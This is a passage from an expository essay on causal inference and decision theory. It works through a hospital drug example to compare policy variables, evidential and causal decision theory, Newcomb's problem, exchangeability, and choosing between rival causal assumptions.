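Dawid normally adds a policy variable only for an intervention that someone could carry out in practice. Ilya Shpitser, who with Pearl had proved the do-calculus complete, discussed this restriction in a published comment on Dawid's foundations paper (Shpitser, 2022). According to Dawid, Shpitser showed that the do-calculus never needs policy variables beyond those that give the original question its meaning.

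The front-door formula illustrates why this is useful. Pearl's derivation includes a step in which someone sets the course of a patient's fever. Ice baths, paracetamol and antibiotics could all bring a fever down, with very different effects on recovery, so it isn't clear what this step means in practice. Dawid gives another derivation, developed with Vanessa Didelez, in which the hospital sets only the drug. With U for hidden fitness, it assumes

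U ⊥ F_T

Z ⊥ (U, F_T) | T

Y ⊥ (T, F_T) | (U, Z).

These statements give

P(y | F_T = t) = Σ_z P(z | t) Σ_u P(y | u, z) P(u).

We can't calculate the inner sum directly because nobody recorded U. But among past patients on the same drug, fitness and fever are independent, so P(y | t′, z) is the average of P(y | u, z) over the fitness of patients who took t′. Weighting these averages by the share of past patients who took each drug gives the average over the whole population. The inner sum therefore equals Σ_t′ P(y | t′, z) P(t′), which is the front-door result.

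Shpitser's derivation uses the intended treatment T* and leaves out U. Dawid regards the choice between T* and U as a matter of taste. He also applies the restriction less strictly than Shpitser seems to, and would accept an artificial intervention if it made the analysis easier.

Shpitser also doubted whether decision-focused causal inference has a clear role in empirical science as practised today. Dawid called this a fair point but said it applies equally to potential outcomes and causal graphs. In partial defence, he argued that scientists need to apply study findings in everyday practice, which also requires an invariance assumption. For the infusion, one value of the policy variable could stand for treatment by specialists and another for treatment by the regular staff.

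### Do policy variables make the assumption easier to notice?

An explicit policy variable lets readers draw an objection as an arrow. In the severity graph, the two missing arrows from F_T correspond to questions that hospital staff can answer: whether the order would change how ill patients are when they start treatment, and whether the drug would work as well as it did before. A nurse who expected the drug to be delivered less well under the order could not draw that objection in a plain causal graph, because it has no node for the order.

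But an analyst can easily draw F_T → T out of habit and never consider the other two arrows. In Correa and Bareinboim's graphs, the intervention node has a single arrow, to the variable it targets. Twin models have a similar weakness, because Lattimore and Rohde's procedure automatically shares every parameter except the treatment's.

The label on the policy variable probably matters more than the notation. If F_T = 1 means only "someone sets T to 1", readers can easily forget that different staff will be giving the drug. "From January, regular ward staff give every patient the infusion" describes the action much better, and people who know nothing about causal graphs could say what else it would change.

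## Choosing for oneself: conditioning on the act or on the policy

A patient choosing their own drug may choose for the same reasons as the people in the records, unlike a hospital that orders one drug for everybody. Suppose that in the severity story, patients picked their own drug without knowing how ill they were. Severe illness makes people anxious, and anxious people prefer T = 1, which has a reputation as the stronger drug. This behavior can produce the same 850 records. Now a new patient has to choose, also without knowing how ill they are.

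In evidential decision theory, the patient treats the choice as evidence. The expected utility of choosing t is

Σ_y P(y | T = t) V(y),

where V(y) is how much the patient values the outcome y. The patient in effect becomes number 851 in the table. Of the people who chose T = 1, 90 per cent were severe cases, compared with 44 per cent of those who chose T = 0, so choosing T = 1 would be bad news about the patient's own health. The chance of recovery is 0.540 given T = 1 and 0.556 given T = 0, and the patient chooses T = 0.

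Causal decision theory lets the probability of an outcome depend on the option chosen only when the dependence is causal rather than merely evidential, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Picking a drug cannot change how ill someone already is, so in Pearl's notation P(y | do(T = t)) replaces P(y | T = t). The chances of recovery are then 0.636 for T = 1 and 0.438 for T = 0, so the patient chooses T = 1.

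Pearl (2021) argues in *Causation and Decision Theory* that conditioning on the act leads to absurd advice. Following this advice, patients would avoid the doctor to reduce the chance that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to reduce the chance of a storm.

### One rule for both theories

The patient can also get the causal answer by ordinary conditioning, as long as the model contains a policy variable. Let F_T = idle mean that the patient picks a drug on impulse, as past patients did, and F_T = 1 that they settle on T = 1 after thinking it through. If severity does not influence the result of that thinking, then Z ⊥ F_T. T = 1 is evidence of severe illness, but F_T = 1 is not, and P(Y = 1 | F_T = 1) is 0.636. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber argues more generally that we can regard probabilities after an intervention as a kind of conditional probability.

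Clark Glymour and his student Christopher Meek had used this idea in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) to reinterpret the whole dispute. They argue that evidential and causal decision theorists mostly talk past each other, because the former condition on an event and the latter on an action to bring that event about. Both can use the same formula for expected utility, but causal decision theorists think that an intervention occurs when somebody decides, and evidential decision theorists think that it does not. On this view, they disagree about how decisions come about, not about what makes a choice rational.

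Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends the proposal to stranger situations, including ones with crystal balls and time travellers. He also recommends drawing a causal model of any decision problem before arguing about it, so that everyone can see the assumed causal structure and the question at issue.

Pearl goes further than Glymour and Meek, who leave open whether a decision is an intervention. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of *Causality* (second edition, 2009), he separates acts from actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside, which others can predict and use as evidence about the person's motives. An action is an option that someone is still considering, and it can be neither predicted nor used as evidence. Pearl avoids calling his own rule "causal decision theory" because he doesn't want to suggest that any non-causal theory could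 guide decisions.

This makes Z ⊥ F_T true more or less by definition. But whether illness affects a patient's reasoning is a fact about the patient, so we can't settle it by definition.

### If severity influences the decision

If anxiety also affects which arguments the patient finds convincing, the graph needs the arrow Z → F_T, and Z ⊥ F_T fails. The other statement for the common-cause case, Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T), still holds, since recovery depends only on severity and the drug. If severity influences considered decisions as strongly as it influenced past impulses, 90 per cent of the people who settle on T = 1 are severe cases. Conditioning on the policy gives 0.540 and 0.556 again, so the patient again chooses T = 0.

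A causal decision theorist would still choose T = 1, using a formula that goes back to the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. We first divide the possibilities according to facts that the patient cannot affect. We then work out the expected utility of each option within each possibility, and weight the results by how probable the patient thought each possibility was before choosing. For this patient the possibilities are a severe case (0.659) and a mild one (0.341), so the formula is

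Σ_z P(z) P(y | T = t, z),

which is the back-door formula, and it gives 0.636 and 0.438. It needs no policy variable. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), concludes that decision theory can use causal models but has no need for interventions.

I think this example shows that Glymour and Meek's reconciliation is incomplete. Both theorists can accept the same graph, including the arrow from severity to the decision, and agree that no intervention occurs. They still recommend different drugs, so at least part of their disagreement is about rational choice.

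For a patient who isn't sure whether severity influences the decision, Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, considers a weighted average of the two calculations, where the weight on the interventional one is the patient's confidence that the decision is an intervention. For our patient, T = 1 is better if that confidence is above about 7 per cent, because T = 1 leads by 0.199 in the interventional calculation and trails by only 0.016 in the other.

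Stern rejects this average because a decision may depend on some background factors and not on others. His example is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, and an obsession with Halloween leads to both yellowish skin and being ostracised at school. Moriah's decision might well depend on how obsessed she is, but she knows it doesn't depend on her iron levels. Under the average, the risk of fatigue would still count as a reason not to colour her skin. Stern's own theory is instead based on her intention and on which factors are connected to it in each causal graph she considers possible.

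### If the patient already knows something

A patient who has seen their test results can condition on severity. T = 1 has the higher recovery rate among both severe and mild cases, so both theories now recommend it. Z ⊥ F_T may still be false, but the calculation no longer needs it, because the patient's choice can't be evidence about something they already know. The only independence still required is Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T).

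Noticing the anxiety would be enough if severity affects the choice only by making people anxious. Among equally anxious patients, those who choose T = 1 are then no more likely to be severe cases than those who choose T = 0. Whatever the share of severe cases among them, T = 1 is ahead by 0.10 to 0.25. Philosophers such as Ellery Eells and Huw Price have used this kind of argument to show that conditioning on everything an agent knows often leads to the causal recommendation. The argument fails if choice and severity are also linked through something the patient can't notice.

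Knowing about an effect of the choice causes a different problem. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. This can be caused by smoking or by a much more dangerous genetic condition. Suppose that 10 per cent of babies have the condition, and that a baby is underweight exactly when it has the condition or its mother smokes. Her baby must then have the condition if she doesn't smoke, but has only a 10 per cent chance of having it if she does. Conditioning on her policy therefore gives her a reason to start smoking, although smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

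Here the genetic condition is independent of the policy, but the two become dependent once we condition on birthweight, which is a collider. So having no arrows into the policy variable does not guarantee that conditioning on it gives the causal answer.

Causal decision theorists disagree about some cases of this type. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, describes someone who would enjoy smoking and knows that it causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. An oracle has revealed that this person's lungs will blacken. On some versions of the theory, the higher chance of cancer that smoking would normally bring is a reason not to smoke, while on others the person should smoke because the lungs will blacken anyway. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for causal decision theory, and that some of the apparent problems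 are instead problems for our theories of what it means to suppose that something happens.

### Choices as evidence about unknown rates

Even if Z ⊥ F_T holds in every graph the patient considers possible, it can fail in the patient's own beliefs. Schwarz illustrates this objection, which comes from Stern, with numbers we can apply to the severity story. Suppose the patient thinks two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, 90 per cent of patients are severe cases and 90 per cent of people who think the matter through settle on T = 1. Under the second, both figures are 10 per cent. Severity and policy are independent under each hypothesis.

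Settling on T = 1 is evidence for the first hypothesis, and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of being a severe case becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

compared with 0.18 after settling on T = 0. If the recovery rates within the severity groups are the same as in the table, conditioning on the policy gives

T = 1: 0.50 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.572

T = 0: 0.25 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.701

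so the patient would choose T = 0. Yet T = 1 is better under both hypotheses. If we work out the recovery rates under each hypothesis and average them with equal weights, as the formula of Lewis and Skyrms requires, T = 1 leads by 0.700 to 0.525.

Stern defends Glymour and Meek's idea against this objection by suggesting that if a choice is really up to the patient, the chances of choosing T = 1 and T = 0 must be equal just beforehand. Each decision would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, so making it would not be evidence for either hypothesis. Stern doesn't claim to have shown that choices are like this, and the assumption is a strong one for ordinary patients, whose decisions a good doctor can often guess.

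### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced other philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted you would take it alone, and left the box empty if she predicted you would take both.

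This has the same structure as the severity story. Z is now the prediction, T is the choice of boxes and Y is the money. Z and T are associated because they have a common cause, such as your disposition to take one box or two. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, conditioning on the act gives

one box: 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000

both boxes: $1,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $51,000

so evidential decision theorists usually take one box. Causal decision theorists usually take both, because the prediction is in the past and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever it was.

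Conditioning on a policy variable recommends taking both boxes if the predictor knows only what people do on impulse. Your considered decision is then independent of the prediction, so taking both boxes gains you $1,000. But if the predictor has foreseen your considered decision, Z ⊥ F_T fails, and conditioning on the policy again gives $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for two. As in the patient's case, Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T) still holds, because the prediction and the boxes you take determine the money.

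In a follow-up to his 2017 post, Schwarz argues that this is the natural way to understand the problem, because you should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever you decide. He had also pointed out that you may be unable to intervene. Your disposition could fully determine your choice, with the predictor making mistakes only because her information about it is imperfect. A robot would be in this position, and robots still have to make decisions. Random muscle twitches would count as interventions in the technical sense, because they have nothing to do with your disposition, but you don't control them.

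Stern agrees that intervention is impossible in some versions of the problem. If your choice cannot possibly differ from the prediction, nothing outside your disposition can influence the choice, and he recommends taking one box. He thinks you still have a decision to make, since you don't yet know what you will do. Someone who sides with Pearl can reply that this isn't a genuine choice, and that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, you should ignore the possibility that you aren't intervening and take both boxes.

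That reply is risky for anyone who is unsure whether their decision is an intervention. With the weighted average that Stern considers, you should take both boxes only if you are about 99.9 per cent confident that it is, because you gain $1,000 if you are right but your expected winnings are $899,000 lower if you are wrong. Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because they deny that taking both boxes loses you a million dollars that was never in the box.

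Another option is to attach the policy variable to something earlier than the act. *Decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares agents that imagine setting their action with agents that imagine setting their own inner workings. If the predictor examined those inner workings, setting them changes the prediction as well as the action. Even a purely causal calculation then favours being the kind of agent that takes one box. This is good advice for someone designing a robot before the predictor examines it, but less clearly helpful to a person already standing in front of the boxes.

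### Does one's own choice have a probability?

Dawid gives a decision variable no probability distribution. The best argument for this is that the comparison of the two drugs does not use the probability of choosing T = 1. Leaving it out also blocks the example with the two hypotheses, where the patient used the probability of each decision to draw conclusions about how common severe illness is. The twin model likewise gives the assigned treatment t* no distribution. The philosopher Isaac Levi also argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, so people cannot assign probabilities to their own options while still choosing among them. A related worry is that someone who already knows what they will do has nothing left to decide.

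However, people have evidence about their own choices and need to use it. A smoker who has smoked in the same bar every Friday for years has good reason to expect to do so again, and should take this into account when deciding whether to go. A forecast doesn't have to end deliberation, either. Stern borrows an argument from the philosopher Michael Dummett that even if there is already a fact about what I will do in five minutes, I can still deliberate because I don't know what it is.

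Stern suggests a compromise in which the smoker can put a probability on smoking tonight if she doesn't stop to think, but perhaps not on the outcome of her present deliberation. In the same way, T can have a distribution when the policy variable F_T is idle, even if F_T has none.

Refusing to give F_T a probability does not settle Newcomb's problem, however. Dawid uses one distribution of outcomes for each action. The chance of finding the million could be 95 per cent if I take one box and 5 per cent if I take both, or it could be the same in either case. We can specify either pair of distributions without giving my choice a probability, so we still need a reason to accept or reject Z ⊥ F_T.

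We need to know both that Z was fixed before the decision and that nothing which helped to fix Z influences the decision. The first condition isn't enough by itself, because the contents of the opaque box and the anxious patient's illness also meet it. A hospital committee can usually give a reason to believe the second, because it chooses the drug for future patients it has never met.

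## How to decide between the rival assumptions

Someone at the hospital usually knows what Z means, but it can be unclear. Suppose Z is the result of a blood test on the second day of treatment, with Z = 1 for low inflammation. The result may reflect how ill patients were on arrival, which may also have influenced what doctors prescribed. Or it may reflect the drug's effect on the first day.

Another 850,000 records of the same kind would not help, because both graphs fit any table.

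### Evidence that could separate the two cases

Time order tests part of the common-cause case. If Z was fixed before treatment, the drug cannot have changed it. This rules out the intermediate-variable case and supports Z ⊥ F_T. Time order does not test Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T), which was false in the example where Z was a rash.

If Z came after treatment, it cannot have influenced the choice of drug, but the two may share a cause. Pearl includes a graph in which Z can come after treatment and we should still adjust for it. For example, frail patients might be more likely to get T = 1 and also more likely to catch a chest infection a few days later, whichever drug they take. If frailty affects recovery only through the infection, the common-cause formula is correct. Pearl suggests that anyone who doubts this write a program based on such a story, use it to generate records and then simulate a randomised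 trial. This can check whether the formula is correct for the story, but it can't check whether the story is true.

It helps more to know how patients came to get each drug. If that depended only on pharmacy stock, the two groups were alike before treatment, so (Y, Z) ⊥ F_T | T is plausible and the overall recovery rates are the right ones to compare. The table would also show that the drug affects Z, because the gap between the groups in the share of patients with Z = 1 (56 against 10 per cent) is about 14 times its standard error. Christensen makes a similar point about the table of 80 patients, where three-quarters of the men got the treatment and three-quarters of the women got the control, a split that random assignment would very rarely produce.

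Records from a second regime can help even without an experiment. Suppose a price change leads doctors to give T = 1 to 80 per cent of patients instead of 47 per cent, and nothing else changes. If P(z) is invariant, 34 per cent of patients will still have Z = 1. If P(z | t) is invariant, the share will fall to 0.2 × 0.556 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 19 per cent. The comparison would mislead if the price change also affected which patients came to the hospital.

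A randomised trial is the most direct test. If the hospital had chosen each of the 850 patients' treatments by coin toss, we would expect these results.

| Expected result | Common-cause case | Intermediate-variable case |
|---|---|---|
| Share with Z = 1 on T = 0 | 34% | 56% |
| Share with Z = 1 on T = 1 | 34% | 10% |
| Recovery rate on T = 0 | 44% | 56% |
| Recovery rate on T = 1 | 64% | 54% |
| Recovery rates when Z = 0, on T = 0 and T = 1 | 25%, 50% | 25%, 50% |
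| Recovery rates when Z = 1, on T = 0 and T = 1 | 80%, 90% | 80%, 90% |

The first two rows test whether P(z) or P(z | t) is invariant. The last two test Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T), which both cases require, so they cannot distinguish between the cases. If the trial found very different rates in those last two rows, both cases would be wrong.

A small trial could distinguish the two cases, since 100 patients on T = 1 would include about 34 with Z = 1 in one case and about 10 in the other. Comparing recoveries directly could take far longer, because in the intermediate-variable case a trial would need about 32,000 patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that T = 0 is better (at the 5 per cent significance level).

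### Lindley and Novick's two stories

*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) tells two stories about a table of 80 patients that Pearl later used. In the table, the recovery rate with treatment is 10 percentage points higher overall but 10 points lower in each group. In the medical story, the groups are men and women. Perhaps the doctor distrusted the treatment and was reluctant to give it to women, who recover less often.

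For a new patient of unknown sex, Lindley and Novick give men and women equal weight. The chance of recovery is then 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 40 per cent with the treatment and 50 per cent without it, so they prefer the control.

In the agricultural story, white and black varieties of plant replace treatment and control, high yield replaces recovery, and height replaces sex. Here Lindley and Novick recommend the white variety, because variety affects how tall the plants grow.

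They explain the difference with exchangeability, an idea from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A group of patients is exchangeable in recovery if, for the person making the judgement, the joint probability of their outcomes stays the same when we swap patients. With three patients, it would be just as likely that only the first recovers as that only the third does. A new patient is exchangeable with the group if this still holds after we add them to it. In a large group, the new patient's chance of recovery is then the group's recovery rate.

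The choice depends on which past cases the new one is exchangeable with. In the medical story, a new patient is exchangeable with past patients of the same sex who had the same treatment, but not with everyone who had that treatment, because 75 per cent of the treated patients were men. In the agricultural story, a new plant is exchangeable in both height and yield with all past plants of its variety. For our 850 patients, the right comparison is with people of the same severity on the same drug if Z is severity, and with everyone on the same drug if Z is fever.

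The test does not always favour comparing people who had the same value of something measured beforehand. Lindley and Novick became interested in the subject through a study of two teaching methods, each used with a different group of students, all of whom took an exam first. Exam scores are partly luck, so a student who gets 60 in a strong group is probably abler than one who gets 60 in a weak group. A new student who gets 60 is therefore not exchangeable with the students in each group who got the same score. The hospital would have a similar problem if its doctors had recorded severity only roughly.

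### Does exchangeability depend on causal knowledge?

Lindley and Novick call causality a useful guide to exchangeability, and time order a useful guide to causality. But they chose not to base their account on causes because the concept "does not seem to be well-defined".

In *Simpson's Paradox: An Anatomy*, an extract from his book *Causality*, Pearl asks how exchangeability can be any better defined than the considerations people use to judge it. He points out that even a randomly chosen past patient would not be exchangeable with the rest if someone else now chose the treatment. Like Glymour and Meek before him, he thinks Lindley and Novick's conclusions really come from informal causal arguments.

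Pearl's best evidence is how Lindley and Novick justify equal weights for men and women. They say that the decision to treat does not depend on the patient's unknown sex, so sex and treatment are independent. Pearl replies that the decision does not depend on the patient's unknown later blood pressure either, yet treating the two as independent would give the wrong answer. The same reasoning fails in the fever story. A hospital-wide order does not depend on whose fever will break, but if we conclude from this that 34 per cent of fevers will break on either drug, we choose T = 1, the worse drug. We need to know whether the drug affects Z, and Pearl says that Lindley and Novick had no notation for this.

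*The Role of Randomization in Inference* (Lindley, 1982) explains, without mentioning causes, when exchangeability fails. Suppose a hidden factor that affects recovery also influenced which treatment past patients received, but does not influence the choice for the new patient. The new patient is then not exchangeable with past patients on the same treatment. This problem does not arise if the earlier allocation was "haphazard", meaning that the experimenter judges it unlikely to be connected with anything relevant. A coin toss is a convenient way to allocate haphazardly, but using whichever treatment the pharmacy had in stock could work too.

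In a June 2000 letter to Pearl, published on *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, Lindley wrote that Pearl's concept could reasonably replace exchangeability in this context. But a few days later, in *On causality and decision trees (cont.)* (Lindley, 2000), he added that he did not see how causality completely resolves the problem of assessing the probabilities, and that exchangeability does not do so either.

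Dawid keeps exchangeability but separates two versions of it. Pre-treatment exchangeability means that if everyone, including the new patient, were given the same drug, their outcomes would be exchangeable. This is reasonable if we know of nothing that distinguishes these people beforehand. Post-treatment exchangeability means that a new patient who takes T = 1 would be exchangeable with the people who actually received it, and only this version lets us use their recovery rate directly.

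The first version is plausible in both of our stories. Dawid needs ignorability to get from the first version to the second, and ignorability is plausible in the fever story but fails in the severity story unless we compare patients of equal severity.

He also defines a concomitant as a variable whose distribution is the same whatever treatments people receive. Variables fixed before the treatment decision normally qualify, so sex is a concomitant, but plant height and later blood pressure are not. This definition gives Lindley and Novick the distinction they lacked, and it is a good reply to the charge that the causal assumptions are unstated. But someone still has to know whether the drug affects Z, so Pearl is right that exchangeability cannot replace that knowledge.

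### Choosing while in doubt

If the hospital must choose before it can find out, it can weigh the two cases by how likely it thinks they are. Let p be its credence, or degree of belief, in the common-cause case, and 1 − p its credence in the intermediate-variable case. The expected advantage of T = 1 is

0.199p − 0.016(1 − p).

This is positive whenever p is above about 0.073. Even a hospital that is 90 per cent sure of the intermediate-variable case should choose T = 1, for an expected gain of about 6 recoveries per 1,000 patients. In Lindley and Novick's table, where the two possible errors are equally harmful, the threshold is one half.

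Finding out which case is true is useful only if it might change the choice. At p = 0.5, the hospital would choose T = 1 without further information. It would have a 50 per cent chance of learning that T = 0 is better, and switching would then gain 0.016 recoveries per patient. On average, the information would therefore add about 0.008 recoveries per patient, or 8 per 1,000.

| Credence in the common-cause case | Better choice | Expected advantage of T = 1, per 1,000 patients | Value of learning the truth, per 1,000 patients |
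|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | T = 0 | −11 | 4 |
| 0.073 | Either | 0 | 14 |
| 0.25 | T = 1 | 38 | 12 |
| 0.50 | T = 1 | 92 | 8 |
| 0.90 | T = 1 | 177 | 2 |

Dawid notes that the expected value of extra data is never negative, but this does not count any losses from collecting them. At p = 0.5, a trial patient's chance of recovery is on average 9 percentage points lower with T = 0 than with T = 1. A trial that gave T = 0 to 50 of 100 patients would therefore lead to between four and five fewer expected recoveries than giving all 100 T = 1. It would take about 590 later patients to make up for this.

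A cheaper option is to give everyone T = 1, which the hospital would do anyway, and continue the blood tests. If only about 10 of the first 100 patients have Z = 1, the hospital should switch to T = 0. But a sudden influx of sicker patients could also lower the number with Z = 1, and the hospital couldn't detect this without a control group.

### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold of 0.073 applies only if one of the two cases is true. But doctors may have prescribed according to severity and the drug may also have changed the blood test result, in which case neither formula is right.

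Other hidden causes could matter even more. In the front-door story, T = 0 is better by 22 points. If the hospital gives that story a credence of 10 per cent, its credence in the common-cause case must be above about 17 per cent for T = 1 to be the better choice. Where a hidden cause allows only bounds on the effect, the hospital would also need to judge where the true value lies within them.

The calculation also treats the recovery rates in the table as exact. Treating them as uncertain hardly affects the choice, since the threshold is 0.079 with Lattimore and Rohde's uniform priors. But even if we knew that the intermediate-variable case was true, there would still be about a 32 per cent chance that T = 1 is the better drug.

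The hospital may care about more than recovery, and its order may affect more than which drug patients receive. Suppose the side effects of T = 1 are as bad as losing 5 recoveries per 100 patients. The threshold then rises to about 0.31. At p = 0.5, T = 1 is still better, but learning which assumption is true is worth about 33 recoveries per 1,000 patients instead of 8.
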